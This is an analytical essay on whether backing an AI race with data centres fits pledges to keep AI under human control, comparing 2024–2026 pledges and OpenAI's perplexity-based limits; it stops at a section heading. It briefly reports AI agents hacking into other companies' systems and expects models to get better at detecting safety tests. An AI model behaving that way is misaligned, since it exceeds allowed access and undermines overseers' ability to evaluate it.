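# Supporting the AI race while pledging to keep AI under human control

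## The two commitments and how they could conflict

Many politicians and technology executives want their own country to lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and they back the data centres and power plants this requires. They also promise that humans will stay in control of AI. The question is whether one person can consistently hold both commitments.

President Donald Trump acted on both commitments within a few hours on 29 September 2026. At the White House, he and executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Speaking to reporters on the driveway afterwards, with the executives standing behind him, he renewed his support for a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety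 pact, backs more data centers* (2026) quotes him as saying that a community's only reason to oppose a data centre was a wish to "end up being backwards and poor". Earlier that day he had promised to "never stifle" the technology's growth. He also described the contest with China as one with a winner, a loser and no "second place", according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

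Two of the signatories commented on how the commitments fit together. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the gathering that "trust and innovation are not in conflict", which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the day's credo. *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed with Trump that "whoever wins AI wins" and added that the technology "has very real risks". Amodei left open how those two thoughts combine. Either man's view is hard to judge without first defining "race", "control" and "conflict", because people use all three words loosely.

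### Frontier AI, compute and the race

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. The same general-purpose system can draft a contract, write software and plan an experiment. Developers train such a system by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its output fits an enormous stock of examples. They then run the finished system for users, which engineers call inference. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that companies increasingly connect these systems to software tools and other computers, so that the systems can carry out tasks as well as write about them. These connections also made control a practical concern. By the time of the White House meeting, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into other companies'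 systems.

Training and running AI models both require compute, the computing power that chips in data centres supply. The chips use a lot of electricity, so politicians who want more frontier AI soon end up arguing for substations and power plants, often against people who live nearby.

Governments call this a race because they expect the leader to gain power over other states as well as money. The US strategy of July 2025, America's AI Action Plan, treats winning as imperative for national security and the economy, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. Trump wrote in it that breakthroughs could "reshape the global balance of power". He sees China as the rival, and in November 2026 he told reporters that it was second to the United States and suggested that nobody else was close. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a defensive reason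 for the same policy. He argued that Chinese models are dangerous and that the best protection against them is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

"Superintelligence" now has two meanings in this debate. In the AI field, it means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Yadav's *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* points out that nobody has built it. But on the evening of the accord, Trump signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the scope that AI already had in federal law. Under U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C.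 § 9401 (Definitions)*, that covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, including an ordinary spam filter. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition. After the midterm elections, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule could face a free-speech challenge.

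The double meaning can mislead people. When Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins" in November, he was talking about AI in general, under the order's definition. Amodei had quoted the same slogan in September with "AI" instead of "SI." A listener who knows only the older meaning of SI would hear a plan to build a superhuman machine before China does, which is a different goal with different risks.

### What "racing" can mean

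People who want to "win the AI race" may have any of four aims in mind.

*Staying ahead* means keeping a lead over a rival, measured in the months the rival would need to catch up. Bessent's "We must stay ahead" expresses only this aim. The aim has no end point, and a country can meet it at any speed as long as the rival doesn't catch up. On the opening page of the Action Plan, in the copy Chiang reproduces, the administration likewise set out to "achieve and maintain" dominance.

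*Going as fast as possible* is an aim a country could have even without competitors. Trump's promise never to stifle the technology sounds like this aim, although his stated reason, that "we're leading by a lot", is about staying ahead. Officials easily treat the two aims as one. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the removal of rules as a way to protect America's ability to lead, which makes speed a means of staying ahead. But a country can stay ahead without going as fast as it could. If it is nine months ahead and spends six of those months on safety tests while its rival keeps its pace, it is still three months ahead.

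*Reaching superintelligence first*, in the older sense of "superintelligence", has a finish line, so a country could lead for a decade and still lose in the last month if its rival crossed first. Talk of a race with no second place suits this aim best, because coming second in an ordinary technology market is usually tolerable. The aim makes the strong assumption that whoever arrives first gains something the runner-up can never recover.

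A country *leads in use* if its hospitals, factories and ministries adopt AI faster than those of other countries. It could do this with last year's systems, or even with systems built elsewhere. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a policy of this type, in which the United States seeks to equip its allies with American technology.

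### What "human control" can mean

Promises of control vary just as much, and the narrowest kind requires a person to decide on each grave action. The understanding on military AI between Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in November 2026 is an example. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying that no "major military operation" should start "without a human being involved". Such a promise covers a few decisions and does not otherwise restrict the technology.

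A wider demand is that *the developer can correct and stop its system*. The company must be able to find out what the system is doing, change its behaviour and switch it off, even when the system would otherwise take a different course. The September accord is mostly about this level of control, since the companies committed to checking that their systems behave as their designers intend.

*A society that still steers its own future* is an even stronger requirement. Citizens and their institutions must remain able to decide what AI does in the economy, in government and in war, and to reverse decisions they regret. A society could lose this ability even if every machine obeyed. Firms and ministries might hand over one task after another to AI, each for a sensible reason, until voters could no longer take the tasks back through elections. Or one company might command an enormously powerful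 and perfectly obedient system, which would give that company full control and everyone else very little.

No level guarantees the others. An officer can approve every strike without understanding how the machine chose the targets, and a developer can keep a working off switch for a weapon that fires without human approval. Broad wording hides these differences. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". That promise could apply to any of the three levels, while Bessent's version of the same meeting commits the two governments only on military decisions.

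### Three kinds of conflict

Critics who call a politician's position contradictory may be making any of three charges. The most serious is *logical inconsistency*, which means that no possible course of action could satisfy both commitments. The second is *practical conflict*, which means that someone could satisfy both, but pursuing one makes the other less likely to succeed. The third is *insincerity*, which means that the politician professes a commitment but does not act on it when doing so requires sacrifice. This is a fault in the politician, whether or not the commitments are compatible.

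The difference between logical inconsistency and practical conflict is easy to write down. Let R stand for success in the race and C for continued human control. The commitments are logically inconsistent if "R and C" is impossible. They are in practical conflict if "R and C" is possible and

P(C, given that one pursues R) < P(C, given that one does not).

No formula of this sort will show whether someone is insincere. The evidence is in what people do when a promise becomes hard to keep, and even that is ambiguous, because people also break promises after changing their minds or losing a vote.

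In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans. Plans guide and coordinate what people do later in ways that ordinary desires do not, a point he had also made in *Two Faces of Intention*. He therefore holds plans to a stricter standard than desires. All of a person's plans together must be "internally consistent and consistent with one's beliefs", as he wrote in a later article, *The Stability of Intentions*. This means that if everything I believe is true, it must be possible for me to do everything I intend.

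This standard does not apply to desires. Someone is open to rational criticism for intending two things that, given his beliefs, he could not do together, but not for wanting both. The university notes *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View* use this contrast to explain why beliefs must constrain intentions. So a minister who merely wishes for both leadership and safety has done nothing wrong, and the standard applies to him only once he plans for both.

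The consistency test is fairly lenient. A minister who thinks that racing raises the chance of losing control from 5 percent to 20 percent passes it, because he believes both plans may still succeed. The test does not measure whether he is reckless. The result also depends on each person's beliefs, so two ministers with identical policies can get different results if one believes that engineers will learn to control advanced AI in time and the other is certain that they will not.

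Bratman also requires means-end coherence, which means that people must fill in their plans with at least the steps they believe those plans now require. A government might promise to keep AI under control, believe that doing so takes inspectors and money this year, and plan for neither. It would pass the consistency test if all its promises could come true together, but it would still lack means-end coherence.

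A person can rationally pursue two goals that cannot both be achieved. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman returns to an example from his 1987 book in which someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and aims at a target in each. The player knows that the games are designed so that he cannot hit both targets. He may still sensibly try for each, since that gives him the best chance of hitting one, but on Bratman's account he does not intend to hit both. A politician could pursue AI leadership and human control in the same way and be content with whichever he got. That attitude would be coherent, but it is hardly the one that a public promise to keep AI under human control conveys.

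Some philosophers doubt that consistency among intentions is a requirement of reason in its own right. Bratman names Hugh McCann, Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny as critics, and Kolodny titled a 2008 article "The Myth of Practical Consistency". Bratman (2016) grants that inconsistent intentions can sometimes look like the better way to pursue one's ends. The dispute matters little for public promises, because voters who rely on two promises need to know whether both can be kept, however philosophers explain what is wrong with inconsistent intentions.

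### A test case without AI

A senator could consistently vote to enlarge her country's missile force from 400 to 500 and support a treaty against accidental launch that requires each side to fit every missile with a new lock. The country would build 100 more missiles and fit locks on all 500.

The two commitments still conflict in practice, because each added missile is another that could launch by accident. Suppose, for illustration, that each missile independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accidental launch in a year, and that the lock halves that chance.

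| | Without locks | With locks |
|---|---|---|
| 400 missiles | about 0.4% a year | about 0.2% a year |
| 500 missiles | about 0.5% a year | about 0.25% a year |

If the senator gets both the treaty and the extra missiles, the yearly risk of an accident falls from 0.4 percent to 0.25 percent, and she can truthfully say that the country is safer than before. Her critic can truthfully reply that the treaty alone would have reduced the risk to 0.2 percent. They agree on the numbers, but she compares her policy with the past, while her critic compares it with the best alternative. Much of the dispute about AI likewise comes from comparing policies with different baselines.

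Small changes to the story lead to the other verdicts. If the treaty also caps each side at 400 missiles, nothing she does can satisfy both of her votes, and she is logically inconsistent. If she wrongly believes that the lock does not fit the new missile, her plans fail Bratman's test even though both could in fact succeed. If she praises the treaty in speeches but cuts the money for locks from the budget every year, the natural charge is insincerity.

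The comparison with AI is limited because adding missiles to a force doesn't make each one harder to lock, though it does require more locks. The race in frontier AI makes systems more capable, and capability may be what makes them hard to correct. If so, methods for keeping AI under human control have to improve at least as fast as its capabilities.

### The twelve combinations

Four senses of racing and three levels of control give twelve pairs of commitments. At first sight they look like this:

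| | A person decides each grave action | The developer can correct and stop its system | Society steers its own future |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staying ahead** | Compatible | Compatible while the lead is long | Strained |
| **Going as fast as possible** | Strained | Contradictory if taken literally | Strained |
| **Reaching superintelligence first** | Strained | Contradictory on pessimistic beliefs | Strained even on optimistic beliefs |
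| **Leading in use** | Compatible for rare decisions | Compatible for systems the developer hosts | Strained |

Staying ahead in AI is most compatible with having a person decide each grave action. Bessent said as much when he told an interviewer that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He is right if waiting for a human decision is only a small disadvantage in battle. If armies that wait lose to armies that don't, both governments will find it hard to keep both commitments. The Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command the day after the accord. Whether staying ahead conflicts with developers' control of their systems depends on the length of the lead. A developer that is a year ahead can stop to repair a faulty system, but one that is two weeks ahead may have to choose between the repair and the lead. The race also weakens society's control over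 AI because it never ends. If citizens must match whatever the rival does next, the rival is partly deciding their course, unless the two sides can agree on limits.

Going as fast as possible conflicts most directly with the developer's ability to correct and stop. Correction takes time, and a safety test is of little use if it can never delay a release. The day before the accord, OpenAI held back a new model after internal tests found that it fell short of safety standards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". A company going literally as fast as possible would not skip training a model or hold one back. One way to resolve the conflict is to say that "as fast as possible" always meant "as fast as safety allows", but this also removes most of the content of the aim. Another is to argue that customers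 will trust and buy controllable systems, so work on control is part of going fast. Huang's remark is in line with this second argument, which holds for defects that customers notice.

The other two pairs in that row depend on what is being sped up. A person can still decide on every strike if only research speeds up, but if deployment in the field does too, waiting for that person's decision slows it down. A society may freely vote for speed, but it can keep the choice open only if the consequences arrive slowly enough for the next vote to matter.

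If the goal is superintelligence, whether the two commitments conflict depends on whether anyone can control such a system when it arrives. Someone who expects the control methods to be ready by then can consistently intend both to arrive first and to keep the developer in control. Someone who intends both while certain that the methods will not be ready fails Bratman's test. Most people hold neither belief firmly, and for them the conflict is practical. The officer who approves each grave action faces a milder problem. He can keep giving approval, but if the system's reasoning far exceeds his own, it is unclear how much he is really deciding. Society could still lose control even if the methods work, because a superintelligence that obeys its developer perfectly would let that developer overrule everyone else. Whether the commitments conflict for society therefore depends on who commands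 the system and who can remove them.

Leading in use creates a conflict for only some pairs. A person can decide each grave action while such actions are rare, but approval becomes a formality when a hospital or an army produces thousands a day. A developer can correct a system that runs on its own computers, but may be unable to correct a copy that a foreign customer runs. The US export policy of February 2026 offers allies "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that a country runs under its own authority. Control then passes to the ally's government, which may or may not have the skill to exercise it. Leading in use also calls for wide adoption, which strains society by making it dependent on AI. The more of its work a country gives to AI, the harder it is to take any of it back.

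Trump's statements place him at different points in this grid. His promise never to stifle the technology, if taken literally, contradicts an accord on developers' controls. His claim to be leading by a lot makes the two commitments easier to reconcile, because a country that is far ahead can accept some delay. In November he told a Fox News correspondent that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd reports. He would therefore accept some limits on speed, but not controls that cost too much. A commitment to control can be sincere even if it has a cost limit. Whether his commitment governs his conduct depends on which rules he would accept below that limit, and he did not name any.

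## What the human-control pledges require

The accord that Trump signed on 29 September is the best evidence of which controls he accepts. A pledge to keep AI under human control can conflict with racing only if it forbids or delays something a racer would do, and such pledges differ greatly in whether they do this. Comparing them requires knowing whom each pledge binds, what it requires or forbids, when it takes effect, who checks compliance, and what would count as a breach.

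### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord fits on one page, with the signatures on another. Its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord uses "Super Intelligence" in the government's new, broad sense, but its duties apply only to companies that train and deploy frontier models. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

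The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (how well their behaviour matches what the developers want) during training and deployment, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that the models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
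2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set common standards. They committed to all this whether or not the law requires it, and added that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

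A company that never hired an outside auditor would clearly break the accord. The quality of an audit is harder to judge because, as Business Standard points out, the accord neither creates a common auditor nor sets a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and tests, and the results go to a committee of its own board. No court can enforce the accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

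The companies promise a result only in the clause on hacking, and procedures in the rest. By the time of the signing, Anthropic had reported four intrusions, according to Mascellino, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident. On a strict reading, another such intrusion would breach the accord even if the company had every auditor and committee in place. A company would probably prefer a looser reading, under which taking reasonable precautions is enough to keep the promise.

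The general standard is that the technology "behaves as intended", meaning as its developer intends. A system that reliably designs its own more capable successor would therefore meet the standard if its developer built it to do so. The accord addresses the developer's ability to correct and stop its system, but leaves open what the developer should be trying to build.

None of the four layers limits how fast companies develop AI. They don't cap capability or compute, or require a company to stop training while it repairs a fault. Business Standard describes the aim as strengthening safeguards without slowing development, and Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An audit takes time, and a company that discovered something alarming might well hold back a release, but the pledges leave that decision to the company.

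Trump's signature adds little because all four layers are things companies do. His promise never to stifle the technology conflicts with the accord only where a company has to wait to fix a fault, and even then the company would be stifling it, not the president. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, according to Hindustan Times, but he did not say how it would work.

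### What the companies had promised at Seoul

Most of the signatories had made a stricter promise two years earlier. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, arranged by the British and South Korean governments. The companies included Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

Each company that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. If safeguards could not keep the risks below its thresholds, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The White House Accord has no such rule in its four layers. The accord is firmer on outside checks, since the Seoul signatories only had to explain how outsiders were involved, if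 at all.

The weakness of the Seoul stopping rule is that each company sets its own thresholds. A company that sets them high enough can keep the promise without ever pausing. It can also change them later, and the Seoul text gives nobody the authority to prevent that.

Most of the large American laboratories had published frameworks by the Paris summit, though some other signatories missed the deadline. Companies then revised their frameworks as competition changed. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its policy's pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The Seoul commitments produced written rules, but they did not settle whether a company would keep a burdensome rule once a rival was close behind.

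### OpenAI's statement of November 2026

OpenAI returned to the idea of a stopping point in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay it published on 30 November 2026. The Free Press Journal credits the essay to Altman, Brockman and the company. The essay uses "superintelligence" in its older sense.

OpenAI believes AI should give people as much power over their own lives as possible. It treats this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company looks at AI development through three "lenses". Through the commercial lens, competition drives progress, gives customers a choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Through the national lens, countries need the most capable systems for their security and competitiveness. Through the human lens, everyone shares an interest in superintelligence arriving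 responsibly. OpenAI concludes that developers must keep competing, commercially and nationally, while agreeing on common standards. It objects only to a race with a single company as "the sole winner".

The human-control pledges leave plenty of room for a country to try to stay ahead in AI, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that whoever reaches superintelligence first wins everything.

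OpenAI proposes two principles for the common standards. The first is to set "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond our control if it is vastly beyond our understanding. OpenAI thus grants that a developer's control over its AI would not guarantee that society still steers its own future. The limits could rise as safety techniques earn more confidence and as humans become more capable. The second principle is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

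A limit of this kind, unlike a ban, allows superintelligence but restricts the gap between the machine and the people who live with it.

So far, the principles bind nobody. OpenAI offers them as proposals for an industry standard and has not promised to stop at a limit if its rivals refuse. The essay gives no figure for any threshold and names no one to verify that a developer's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI writes that society should decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" and said that the details would matter a lot.

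OpenAI says it wants common rules so that more cautious companies don't lose ground to their competitors. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. It says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause also shows that a company can sometimes stop without a shared rule.

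The essay comes closest to a promise at the end, where OpenAI says that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than have people lose control of their future because of how it was built. It thinks every frontier laboratory should be ready to promise the same. Taken literally, the statement compares two certain outcomes, but a developer deciding whether to train a model faces only some chance of losing control. OpenAI does not state the largest chance it would accept.

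A little arithmetic shows how much this leaves open. Let superintelligence under human control be worth 1, losing control be worth 0, and never building superintelligence be worth v. OpenAI's sentence commits it only to v > 0. A developer who puts the chance of losing control at p, and who wants the highest expected value, will build if

1 − p > v, or equivalently p < 1 − v.

A company with v = 0.9 refuses to build once the risk exceeds 10 percent, while one with v = 0.2 builds at any risk below 80 percent, yet both could sincerely sign OpenAI's sentence. A more generous reader will say that taking an 80 percent risk already means surrendering control, which is surely closer to what the public would understand by the promise. But that reading requires a threshold for how much risk counts as surrender, and OpenAI's word "sufficient" doesn't set one.

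### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI has a candidate for measuring the thresholds, which is perplexity. Eight days before the essay appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and base shared safety standards on it.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Evaluators then look at the probability it gave to the token that really did come next, and average over a long text the model has never seen:

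L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(each actual token, given the tokens before it)

N is the number of tokens, and perplexity is e raised to the power L. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50, 25 and 50 percent, L would be (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 3, or about 0.92, and the perplexity would be about 2.5. The model's average uncertainty would equal that of a choice among two and a half equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

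Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI publishes L, the logarithm of perplexity, for a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that appeared as L fell. The column of equivalent choices below assumes natural logarithms, the usual convention.

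| Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | fewer than 2.2 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 2.0 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects more new abilities |

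The proposal responds to the problem in the bottom row, that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki admits that OpenAI does not know what will come next and may not be testing for it. A limit triggered by a particular dangerous ability could therefore come too late, while a limit on the score could stop developers before an unexpected ability appears. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are tools that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that the proposal does not specify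 the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a legal or industrial threshold, and Pachocki himself lists several of them, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Companies test on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. No score corresponds to a particular task. Perplexity has an unknown floor because some text is unpredictable in principle. As models approach that floor, smaller and smaller improvements in the score will mean larger jumps in ability. The window from 0.70 to 0.68 is a quarter as wide as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If two laboratories' measurements differ by just 0.02 for technical reasons, one laboratory could pass through the whole window while appearing to be outside it.

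The most damaging weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. It misses what developers add afterwards, including the training that teaches a model to reason at length. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 therefore came from the later stages. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

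Mowshowitz still thinks the measure is useful, especially for following successive models from one company, and he notes that pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3. One researcher at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, preferred it to a limit on compute because much recent progress comes from using the same compute more efficiently. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations. That could close the gap if the other evaluations also have thresholds that developers may not cross.

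If developers did adopt such a limit, it could soon slow them down. Pachocki expects that AI could bring a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027". He also expects today's methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse as models become better at detecting tests, and he doubts that AI will help with monitoring soon enough to keep up. If he is right, developers would reach the limit before they had the tools that would allow them past it, and those still racing would have to wait.

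### Pledges that reject the race

The public pledges against racing call for stopping earlier. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The short statement puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence, calling for a ban on its development until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

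*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) followed in March with the same two conditions. A coalition wrote it over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to the Future of Life Institute. About 900 people and 313 organisations have signed it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Its 33 principles cover all three levels of human control. Under them, humans should choose whether to delegate decisions to AI at all, operators must be able to shut down powerful systems promptly, and major changes to work and society need democratic support.

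Two of these principles would substantially affect how frontier laboratories develop AI. The signatories reject any system designed to improve itself autonomously, which would rule out full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems produce more capable AI systems without human involvement. They also want independent reviewers to examine highly autonomous systems before development begins, unless it is obvious that people can control them. The declaration expressly excludes "industry self-regulation" as a substitute, so the White House Accord, under which companies choose their own auditors, would not meet this requirement.

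Mustafa Suleyman's signature raises the question of how strictly to read the declaration. He leads AI work at Microsoft, where in November 2025 he announced a team to pursue what he calls "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays within limits and serves people. He might say this differs from the superintelligence the declaration would ban, or he might point to the version published by the Future of Life Institute, in which signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. Either answer makes it harder to say what would break the pledge.

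Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, the statement of a campaign led by online video creators, asks for less. It calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Under the accompanying plan, governments would track the specialised chips used for frontier AI, the United States and China would slow down together, and an international watchdog would check on them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks on nuclear material. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

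Someone could sign the Team Human statement and keep racing until a treaty exists. Similarly, people who campaign for higher taxes don't usually pay extra in the meantime, and few would call them hypocrites. The Team Human campaigners argue that anyone who slows down alone is at a disadvantage, and they cite an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked governments to make a slowdown possible.

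The same excuse does not work for an executive who signs the Statement on Superintelligence while planning to build superintelligence before scientists and the public agree. A treaty that slows everyone equally could leave his company in the lead, but his plan can succeed only if the ban he supports fails. If he really intends both, he fails Bratman's consistency test from the previous section.

### The pledges compared

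| Pledge | Whom it binds | What it requires or forbids | When the duty starts | Who checks | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | The signatory companies | Publish a safety framework; do not develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above the threshold | At a threshold each company sets | Mostly the company itself | Going ahead above its own threshold |
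| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Developers, once governments enact a ban | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | As soon as a ban exists | Nobody named | Developing it before both conditions hold |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) | Developers, through laws its signatories want | The same ban, plus off-switches, outside review and no self-improving designs | Before development, for highly autonomous systems | Independent overseers | Building such systems without review or an off-switch |
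| White House Accord (September 2026) | Six companies | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | On training and deploying frontier models | The auditor and the board committee | Leaving out a layer; on a strict reading, any unintended hack |
| OpenAI's statement (November 2026) | OpenAI by its closing promise; other developers if they agree | Do not surrender human control; show sufficient safeguards before each threshold | At thresholds that have no figures yet | Nobody named | Clear only once the thresholds have figures |
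| Team Human's statement (2026) | Governments, if they sign a treaty | Slow down together | When a treaty takes effect | A proposed international watchdog | Exceeding the agreed pace |

The White House Accord forbids nothing that a company racing to build AI would want to do. No company gains from a model that accidentally breaks into strangers' computers, and a company can apply all four layers of control without slowing development. A politician can therefore support both the accord and the race without contradiction, though largely because the accord requires so little of the companies racing.

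The Seoul commitments and OpenAI's proposed standards restrict developers only once they reach a threshold. Below it, developers can move as fast as they like, and they even have a reason to hurry, because reaching the threshold early gives them more time to work out how to go past it. Whether such a pledge conflicts with racing depends almost entirely on where the threshold is and who is allowed to change it.

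Anyone racing to build superintelligence before the safety question is settled cannot honestly sign the Statement on Superintelligence or the Pro-Human Declaration. Someone who only wants his country to stay ahead can sign both, as long as he believes a ban on superintelligence would also hold back its rivals. The declaration's principles don't cap the number of data centres or power plants, so a senator could vote to build more of both and still support the ban, if she wants the computing power for something else.

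### The objection from vagueness

A vague enough promise is compatible with any conduct. If "sufficient safeguards" means whatever a company finds sufficient, no release can breach the promise, and a politician can easily support both the promise and the race. On this view, the accord's compatibility with rapid development shows only that the accord requires little.

The objection is a good one against some clauses, but a vague pledge is not necessarily a weak one. The accord's requirement for a board committee is quite precise, and anyone can check whether the committee exists, but the requirement is weak because having a committee doesn't slow anyone down. OpenAI's limits on superintelligence are vague, but they could become very demanding if someone defined them with a number.

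Defenders of vague pledges reply that such pledges give later rule-makers something to build on. Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, according to Hindustan Times. Within two months, Altman was using its promise to hold meetings to argue for a limit on capability. When he endorsed Pachocki's proposal, he reminded other laboratories that they had agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices, and suggested that discussing perplexity would further those goals, as Mowshowitz reports. Companies that signed the accord don't have to accept his argument, but they can't easily say that common standards don't concern them.

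Bratman's demand for means-end coherence also supports the defenders. A company that sincerely intends to satisfy an outside auditor has to find one, give it access and assign staff to fix the problems the auditor finds. If the company does none of this, critics can point to a specific failure, even if the signatories worded the original promise loosely.

In September 2025 California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks much like the ones they had voluntarily promised in Seoul in 2024. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the law also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so a company can still replace a threshold it finds inconvenient.

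## Whether building data centres and power plants amounts to racing

A politician can support building data centres and power plants without breaking the human-control pledges, but construction could still be the most important part of the race. Defenders of construction reply that a data centre is as neutral as a port or a railway, and that only its use can make it part of a race.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence* reports that Meta budgeted $145 billion, largely for data centres. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of the AI research institute Epoch AI.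 In July 2026, Trump said the United States would need "double the electricity that we have right now" or more, according to IANS's *Trump vows to keep US ahead of China in AI* (2026).

### From electricity to capability

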